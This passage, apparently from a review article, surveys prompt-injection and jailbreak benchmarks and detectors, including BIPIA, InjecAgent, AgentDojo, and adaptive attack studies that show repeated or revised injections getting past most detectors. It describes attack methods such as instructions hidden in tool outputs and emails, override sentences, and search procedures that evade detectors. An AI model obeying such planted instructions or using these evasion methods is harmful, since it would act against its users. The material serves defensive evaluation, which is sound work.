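In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Yi, Kiciman and colleagues built the BIPIA benchmark from existing material, including 100 real emails, 1,000 questions about tables and 100 programming problems from Stack Overflow. They wrote the 250 attack instructions themselves, five for each of 30 kinds of text attack and 20 kinds of code attack. Each instruction goes at the beginning, middle or end of an email, table or other text. An attack succeeds if the model's answer shows that it followed the instruction. They check this with fixed rules, a language model as judge and software that identifies the language of the answer. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4 31% of the time, the highest rate among the 25 models tested.

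BIPIA has a training set and a test set, so developers can also use it to build defences. The two sets contain different kinds of attack, so a defence can't score well just by memorising the training attacks.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) puts the attack in a tool's response. GPT-4 drafted 17 user requests, each paired with a tool response with a field an outsider could write, such as the text of a product review. It also drafted 62 attacker instructions, 30 to harm the user directly and 32 to steal data. Zhan and colleagues corrected the drafts by hand, because about 30% of the instructions lacked details the agent would need to carry them out. Combining every request with every instruction gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 cases.

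Each InjecAgent test starts after the agent has called the right tool and received a hostile response. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool. For data theft, the agent must also send the data to the attacker. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when each began with the same sentence telling the agent to disregard earlier instructions.

In AgentDojo, the agent has to do the whole task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks between them. They paired each task with every attacker goal from the same setting:

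40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

The attack text appears in a place where a third party could plausibly write and that the agent must read to complete its task, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts, for example to see whether the agent transferred money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

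AgentDojo's 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals, and an experiment usually presents them in one or a few standard templates, so a detector that recognises the template can catch hundreds of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add new tasks and stronger attacks, and warned that a fixed set would be of limited use. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

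Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), pairs ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and sentiment analysis, and uses fixed templates to add the second task to the data for the first. The attack succeeds if the model does the second task. None of the tasks involve tools. Four of the five researchers behind the benchmark later worked on DataSentinel, which they tested on the same kind of task pairs.

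### Jailbreak benchmarks

*HarmBench* (2024) used 18 attack methods to try to get 33 language models to comply with a list of harmful requests. A classifier labels each answer by whether the model did what the request asked. This classifier agrees with human judgements about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

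*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes 100 harmful behaviours, some new and some from earlier collections, including HarmBench. It also has a growing public store of prompts that researchers have used as jailbreaks, the source of Unit 42's 123 malicious prompts. Its standard system prompts and scoring functions make results from different teams easier to compare.

A plain harmful request from one of these lists is not a jailbreak, because it contains nothing meant to get around the model's restrictions. Some detector tests count it as an attack anyway. When Fomin did this, Protect AI's second detector caught none of the plain requests but 73.6% of the jailbreaks, while Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the requests and 28.9% of the jailbreaks. The two models have different purposes, so an average score over both kinds of text would depend mostly on how many of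 each the test contained.

### Mozilla.ai's recommendation of PIGuard

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison of open detectors. It tested ten injection detectors on 11,250 emails and about 22,500 tables from BIPIA's test data, all containing attacks. The 11,248 benign prompts came from another collection, WildGuardMix.

The article reports precision (P) and recall (the TPR). With A attacks and B benign texts, these also give the false-positive rate:

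FPR = TPR × (A / B) × (1 − P) / P

For PIGuard on the emails, this is 0.96 × 1.00 × 0.21 / 0.79, or about 26%. The last column of the table below lists rates calculated this way. Each detector's email and table results imply nearly the same rate, as expected, because the benign prompts were the same.

| Detector | Attacked emails caught | Attacked tables caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
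| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 77% | about 32% |
| Protect AI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was a strong guardrail against indirect injection and still let benign prompts through. PIGuard had the best combination of results, but it flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts. This is hard to see from its F1 of 0.91 on the tables because two thirds of the texts in that test were attacks. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.80, the same as Pangolin.

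The larger problem is that the test contained no harmless emails or tables. A detector that flagged every email would have caught every attack in the emails and raised no false alarms on them. The results therefore can't show whether PIGuard recognised the injections or the kind of document they were in.

Mozilla.ai's chief executive, John Dickerson, emailed PIGuard's developers to say that it was effective, according to Miller in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*. But *PIGuard*, in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's toolkit, describes the detector as checking a single user prompt, not a tool output.

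### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool calls

In October 2026, Liu tested whether scores like these predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attack and recorded what the tools returned. The 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, all certain to be harmless.

To get injected outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's attacks in the simulated accounts and ran the same calls again. Any output that differed from its clean version counted as injected. An earlier attempt to search for the attack text had labelled every output carrying one of the main attacks as harmless, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output.

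Liu then did the same with the customer-service simulation τ-bench. It contains no attacks, so Liu added InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test used BIPIA's emails, tables and code, with and without attacks from the test half. Unlike Mozilla.ai, Liu therefore had harmless texts of the same kind as the attacked ones.

The first three result columns below use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's clean outputs. For the last three columns, Liu set a separate threshold on each test to give a 1% false positive rate.

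| Detector | Clean outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Clean outputs flagged, τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Protect AI v1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
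| Protect AI v2, small | 12.1% | 1.4% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 1.8% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 4.8% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
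| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, but even with no attacker present, its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave many harmless outputs very high scores, including 1.00 for a message confirming a password change. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% therefore required a threshold so high that PIGuard missed nearly all the attacks.

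To compare the rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation:

(agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. In 53 of these pairs, the detector that did better on BIPIA also did better on AgentDojo, and in the other 52 it did worse. This gives a rank correlation of 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one reverses the other, and around 0 means they are unrelated. Picking the better of two detectors by BIPIA score would therefore have worked about as well on AgentDojo as tossing a coin.

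Detectors' scores on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, had a correlation of 0.28, and their scores on BIPIA and τ-bench had a correlation of 0.31. With only fifteen detectors, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but a moderate relationship is still possible. Some detectors performed very differently on the two agent benchmarks. Prismor caught 72.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

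Some of the detection rates are imprecise because only about six of the 585 benign outputs in the AgentDojo comparison determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. One of the two language models Liu tried as judges caught 55.3% of the attacks, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's interval on AgentDojo is only 0% to 4.4%, so chance can't explain its fall from 95.1% on BIPIA. Liu also chose each threshold on the test texts, which makes every detector look slightly better than it would in use. The attacks didn't adapt to the detectors.

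### What PIGuard had seen before

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for benchmark texts. It contained 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including full emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks and some without. These texts included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails, but none of the attacks from the test half.

PIGuard had been trained on indirect injection, although Mozilla.ai had described the task as outside the detectors' training. The attacks in Mozilla.ai's test were new to PIGuard, but it had trained on other attacks by the team that created them, in the same kinds of document.

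Liu then checked whether training on the attack text helps a detector. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, but as short prompts, not inside tool responses. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Training on the attack text evidently didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

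From this, Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Horizon-Labs's detector supports this, because it was trained on inputs similar to those in both agent benchmarks and did best on both. However, Liu could examine the training data of only two detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs's, and the search would have missed paraphrases.

Other detectors in the table don't fit the explanation as well. According to their documentation, neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Prismor had training data from agents, yet both caught most of AgentDojo's attacks. Liu points out that AgentDojo's templates address the model directly and read much like the direct injections Prismor was trained on. So both the wording of the attack and the form of the document around it matter.

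The attacker's goal also differs between the benchmarks. Every attack in the two agent tests is meant to make the agent do something consequential, but many of BIPIA's aren't. Some ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's. PIGuard caught 93% of these task-irrelevant attacks, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's own request, while one of the judges caught 1%. This difference in goals probably explains part of the poor correlation with BIPIA, but it can't explain the low correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench, where every attack is meant to make the agent take an action.

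### Leaving out a whole data set

A detector can have the same problem even if nothing from its test appears in its training data. Fomin showed this with 18 public data sets containing about 105,000 texts. The data sets included BIPIA, InjecAgent, HarmBench, a password-guessing game, business emails and ordinary requests to chatbots. Fomin trained linear probes on language models' activations and tested them in two ways.

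The usual method, cross-validation, divides all the texts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every data set therefore appears in both training and testing. In the second method, Fomin trained on all the data sets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each data set.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with a whole data set left out. A randomly chosen benign text therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen attack 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Qwen 3.5 2B, the smallest of the four language models, had the largest drop, from 0.998 to 0.829.

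Six of the data sets have an official test split. For each, the table compares the probe's accuracy on that split after training on the rest of the set with its accuracy after training on no data from the set. The two columns use somewhat different samples.

| Data set | Official test portion | Whole set left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password game) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
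| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails (all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Neither the high scores on the official portions nor the choice of language model predicted the drop. When InjecAgent was left out of training, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, and one on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

Part of the fall in AUC could come from Fomin's combining of scores from many separately trained probes, whose scores between 0 and 1 may not be comparable. But accuracy also fell, and calculating it doesn't require combining scores. Some harmless texts also appeared in more than one data set, which would have made the test on a left-out data set slightly too easy.

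### Learning the source of a text

One possible reason for the gap is that a probe learns where a text came from. Six of Fomin's data sets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. A probe that can recognise the formatting of the Enron emails can label all of them benign without learning anything about attacks.

The model's activations contain enough information for a detector to usually tell which data set a text came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the data set from these activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Always guessing the largest data set would have been right about 14% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a longer list of features that are easier to interpret.

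To find out whether the attack detector relied on such information, Fomin calculated a retention score for each feature j:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight after training on all the data sets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight with data set i left out. A score near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever data set is missing, and a score near 0 means its weight depended almost entirely on one data set. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a score below 0.5. In Gemma 3 27B, 22 of the 50 did.

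These features don't explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which data set an example came from. If those directions had carried only that information, accuracy on unseen data sets should have risen or stayed the same. Instead, it fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of hostile emails and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The signals that identify a data set seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which would explain why none of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

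### How common the problem is

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine common mistakes in security research on language models. They reviewed all 72 relevant papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least one mistake, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases found.

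| Problem | Papers affected (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 |
| Test data in the training data, or other data leakage | 47 |
| Conclusions about models that the researchers didn't test | 34 |
| Texts cut off to fit the model's input | 24 |
| The same or an inadequate prompt for every model | 23 |
| Reliance on features unrelated to the task | 22 |

These counts include papers where the reviewers thought a problem likely but couldn't confirm it. Of the 47 papers counted as having data leakage, 27 were suspected cases of this kind, often because the test data had been public before a company trained the model. (A later passage in the paper gives the share with leakage as 57%, not 65%.) The survey also covers far more than injection detectors. Many of the papers use language models to find faults in software, so the counts don't measure how often detector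 papers make these mistakes.

Evertz and colleagues measured how leakage affects a model that finds vulnerable code. When they put 20% of the test data into the training data, the model's F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, which is enough to reverse the order of many detectors in a published comparison.

The exact version of a language model can affect how well it works as a judge. In a test on hateful tweets, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% and another caught 41%. A paper that reports results for "GPT-4" without the version could be describing either. The wording of the judge's instructions can matter even more. Fomin tried four wordings with the same Llama model, and the share of indirect injections the model caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

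### Are standard splits good enough?

PIGuard's developers could reply that they followed accepted practice. Machine-learning researchers routinely train on one part of a data set and test on another, and Yi and colleagues published a training half of BIPIA for this purpose. The search of PIGuard's data found no attack from the test half, and the copied emails could all have come from the training half.

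The developers' use of a standard split is defensible because it shows whether training worked at all and lets researchers compare training methods on equal terms. BIPIA's split is also stricter than a random one, because its training and test sets contain different kinds of attack. The developers published their data, which allowed Liu to find the overlap. Most of the others in the comparison published too little for anyone to check.

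A detector's BIPIA score isn't enough reason to choose it for an agent. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves of BIPIA at a 1% false positive rate, and 95.1% of those from the test half alone. Its detection rate fell by less than three percentage points on new kinds of attack from the same benchmark, but by 93 points on AgentDojo. BIPIA's two halves contain different attacks, but the same people wrote them and the kinds of document are the same. An agent's tool outputs may differ from BIPIA in both respects.

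Developers can avoid the problem by training on material from outside the test benchmark. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), for example, trains its detector on Wikipedia text and a separate collection of instructions, and tests it on BIPIA, which overlaps with neither. A good score on BIPIA is then better evidence that the detector can handle unfamiliar documents, though BIPIA is only one kind of unfamiliar material.

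If a company trains a detector on its own agent's tool outputs, future harmless outputs will probably resemble the harmless ones in the training set, so a standard train-test split should give a fair estimate of the false-positive rate until the tools change. The estimate of the detection rate is much less reliable, because an attacker has no reason to write texts like those in the training set.

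### What carries over to other tests

Detectors' rankings were more consistent across benchmarks for false alarms than for detection. Liu ranked the detectors by the share of clean tool outputs they flagged, and the rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench had a correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, about five in six pairs of detectors came out in the same order on both. This agreement is unlikely to come from shared material, because the two benchmarks have different creators, tasks and data formats.

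Earlier results are consistent with this. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that a Protect AI detector raised too many false alarms on AgentDojo and made the agent much less useful. Shi and colleagues later measured a false-alarm rate of 28.4% for Protect AI's classifier, close to the 30.1% that Liu found for its second version. A Deepset detector flagged more than half of Mozilla.ai's benign prompts and 82.4% of Fomin's benign texts. Liu left a Deepset detector out of the comparison because it raised too many false alarms.

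Two exceptions are Prismor, which flagged 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo but 46.2% on τ-bench, and Prompt Guard 1, which flagged 31.9% on AgentDojo but 4.8% on τ-bench. A low rate on one agent benchmark is therefore encouraging but doesn't replace a test on the company's own tools.

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of clean tool outputs on τ-bench. Qualifire's Sentinel flagged 18.2% of general text but almost no tool outputs. A company that tested both only on documents could easily reject the better detector for its agent.

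Training on agent-like inputs also seems to help in more than one test. Horizon-Labs's detector caught at least 82% of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, and Wolf Defender, built for untrusted content, caught at least 73%. Both rarely flagged clean outputs. But Sheltron, also trained on agent-like data, caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Wolf Defender's documentation reports an evaluation on attacks taken from AgentDojo, and its training data isn't public, so overlap between that data and the benchmark could account for some of its AgentDojo score.

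The benign outputs in both benchmarks are also mostly short records from simulated databases, while a working agent may receive whole web pages, error messages and long email threads, some of which contain legitimate instructions. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties in shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. A detector that treats any instruction in a tool output as an attack could score well on the simulated records and still block many of these tasks.

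## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

Most detector benchmarks contain static attacks, which researchers wrote without knowing what defence the attacks would face. But an attacker whose email fails can change the wording and send another. Adaptive tests measure how well a defence stops attackers who do this. The results depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker know, what feedback they provide and how many tries they allow.

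### What the attacker knows and sees

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access an attacker can have to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. With less access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the model's scores for the possible outputs. With the least, the attacker sees only the final answer or label.

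Scores are much better feedback than a yes or no, because they show whether a change helped even when the detector still flags the text. Someone attacking the email assistant from outside would usually get neither. They would receive the confidential messages if the injection worked, but if it failed, they couldn't tell whether a detector blocked it, the model ignored it or the user never asked for a summary.

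Anyone can download an open detector such as PIGuard and see how it scores a prompt, so an attacker who knows which detector a company uses may not need feedback from the company's own system. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following an old principle of cryptography that a system shouldn't rely on its design staying secret.

### Success over repeated tries

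Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance of at least one success is 63%, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can try a hundred times. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 tries to 9.5%, but over 1,000 tries it is again 63%.

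Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks are harder to attack than others. If p is 2% for half of an agent's tasks and zero for the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries on each task would succeed on only 43% of them. When p varies between tasks, using the average p in the formula overestimates the success of plain repetition. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula gives, because p rises as the attempts go on.

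Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's red-teaming results for Claude Opus 4.5, obtained with tools from the security company Gray Swan. Indirect injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some targets evidently resisted nearly every attack, but the single-attempt rate is still a very poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. Anthropic has released several newer models since, so these aren't its current rates.

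A company can also try to keep k low, for example by suspending users who set off several alarms. That is harder with indirect injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

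Nasr and colleagues used four methods. The first calculates gradients from the model's weights, the second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and the third is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. Each method repeats the same cycle of proposing texts, running them against the defended system, scoring the results and using the scores to propose better texts. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated search can also find texts that the scoring software wrongly counts as successes.

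The table gives the highest success rate they report for an automated attack.

| Defence | Approach | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
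| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Text classifier | Over 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Text classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's closed service | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Text classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer detection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | 95% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for the same attacks against spotlighting and sandwiching. Against MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its design. Knowing the design helped, but feedback and repeated tries were enough for most of the successes.

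In the tests of detectors, an attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and made the agent carry out the attacker's goal. A success rate above 90% appears to mean that the search eventually found a working text in more than 90% of scenarios. The detector may still have caught most of the texts tried along the way.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the rates with each other because they followed each defence's original test procedure where they could. PIGuard's lower figure may also partly reflect a tendency to flag more text of every kind, which makes a detector harder to get past. It flagged 29.5% of clean AgentDojo outputs in Liu's comparison. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors couldn't have caught many of the successful texts without also flagging much more benign text.

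Human attackers did at least as well as automated search. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching, 69 against MELON and 123 against detectors at the strictest setting. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted as a success if any participant broke it, and hundreds of people were trying, so the number of attempts (k) was large.

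### How realistic is such an attacker?

Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt against it, and they set no tight limit on computing power. A fraudster who sends out fake invoices has neither advantage. If beating a filter takes thousands of queries, the filter may lead most attackers to look for an easier target.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can beat in 24 hours isn't secure in any strong sense. That is a reasonable standard for a developer who claims that a defence is robust. But a company choosing a filter also needs to know how many attackers would make the effort, which the study didn't measure.

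The competition's participants succeeded with only limited information and feedback, which weakens the objection. But there were hundreds of them, so we can't tell from their results how one attacker with a few tries would fare.

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, since they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The static benchmarks are at least relevant to such attacks. An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but it can't prove that the defence would hold against a stronger attack.

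### Training against attacks that change

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, repeated the comparison with small open models. They tested seven defences on AgentDojo, including Prompt Guard, PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. Their adaptive attackers could observe what the agent did but had no access to the model's internals. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones.

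With Qwen3 4B as the agent, the average of these highest rates rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. But the researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running every search on every case would have taken too many resources. Part of the rise could come from using cases that were easier to attack.

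Another of their experiments supports this. With no defence in place, attacks on Qwen3 4B succeeded 33.3% of the time with a group of static attacks and 57.5% with an adaptive search. The searches probably also found texts that worked better on the model itself, which would raise the success rate whatever the defence.

When the researchers tried to strengthen the model by training it on adaptive attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, the success rate of a family of attacks missing from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacker had found two working templates and kept reusing them, so the model learned little about other attacks.

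Their own method, RETA, changes the training of both the simulated attacker and the defended model. The attacker earns an extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already found. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the software measures how new the strategy is by checking how well a dictionary of earlier strategies explains it. The defended model learns to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request.

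The reasoning clearly helped even without the rest of the method. Among models trained on attack examples, it cut the success rate of an adaptive search from 40.0% to 27.5%, and that of unfamiliar static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. The model completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks after training with reasoning, compared with 49.5% after the same training without it and 61.9% before either kind of training.

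The benefit of the diversity reward is less certain. Over five phases of training, the success rate of a held-out attack fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. But the two versions started 30 points apart and finished only five points apart.

With the complete RETA method, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those averages correspond to seven and nine successes out of 240. These results are much better than those of the older defences, but RETA's developers ran the attacks themselves. A public competition like the one Nasr and colleagues held would be a harder test.

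### Revising injections from live websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by revising existing injections, most of them observed on live websites. The researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. In each test, they ran the agent on a page with the original injection and checked its answer and any changes it had made to files or messages. If the attack failed, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and another revised the injection. They allowed up to 64 attempts and reset the simulated environment before each one.

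The table's third column applies the formula for independent tries to the original success rate. The last two columns divide the revised attacks by goal.

| Agent's model | Original injection | 64 independent tries at that rate | Revised over up to 64 tries | Goal: change the answer | Goal: take an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
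| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 32% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 85% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Because tasks differ in difficulty, repeating the same injections would have succeeded less often than the third column suggests. The revisions must therefore account for much of the success against GPT-5.5, Haiku and Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant to revised attacks, but the original injections had worked on it more often than on GPT-5.5, so a ranking based on them would have put those two models in the wrong order.

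Attackers got Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to give a manipulated answer much more often than to take a harmful action. A company whose agent only summarises web pages may therefore face more frequent attacks that checks on tool calls can't stop.

These success rates are for agents without a separate detector. A detector might have stopped some of the attacks, because models sometimes follow injections they can recognise. In a separate test with the original injections, Chen and colleagues asked 15 models both to classify pages and to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it.

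But detectors also flag benign pages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general models that Chen and colleagues prompted to act as detectors, and it flagged 14% to 15% of benign pages. They also trained a much smaller detector, partly by teaching it to score each attacked page above the same page without the injection. It flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of benign pages, depending on the format, and had a higher F1 than any of the general models. Those scores come from fixed injections, so they don't predict how the detector would do against revised ones.

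### Retraining WARD

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small detector for web agents, trained partly on adaptive attacks. The detector reads the user's task, the page's code and a screenshot. Its developers first trained it on about 177,000 examples, then gave a simulated attacker up to five attempts at each page in a further set. They trained the detector on the attempts that got past it and repeated the process.

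When WARD's developers allowed ten attempts on websites missing from the training data, the attacker beat WARD in at most 5.6% of cases. They also used PIArena, another team's framework for adaptive attacks on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. On average, those attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, 46% against DataSentinel and 92% against both Prompt Guard 1 and PromptArmor. In the adaptive test by PromptArmor's developers, only 0.3% of attacks had succeeded. The two tests of PromptArmor used different tasks and attackers, so "robust to adaptive attacks" can describe very different levels of protection.

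WARD did badly in a later test by another team. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with pop-ups that look like routine website notices but lead to something the attacker controls. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes into 180 pages for each of two types of agent. A browser-use agent gets a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while a computer-use agent gets only the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake login form or granted a permission before the defence intervened.

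In the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defence and revised the pop-up over at most ten rounds, using the defence's explanations or the agent's responses as feedback. The model had no access to the detector's weights. The table gives the success rates for some of the defences, but the averages cover all 11 for browser-use agents and all ten for computer-use agents. The averages for the fixed pages are calculated from the individual results.

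| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, 2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
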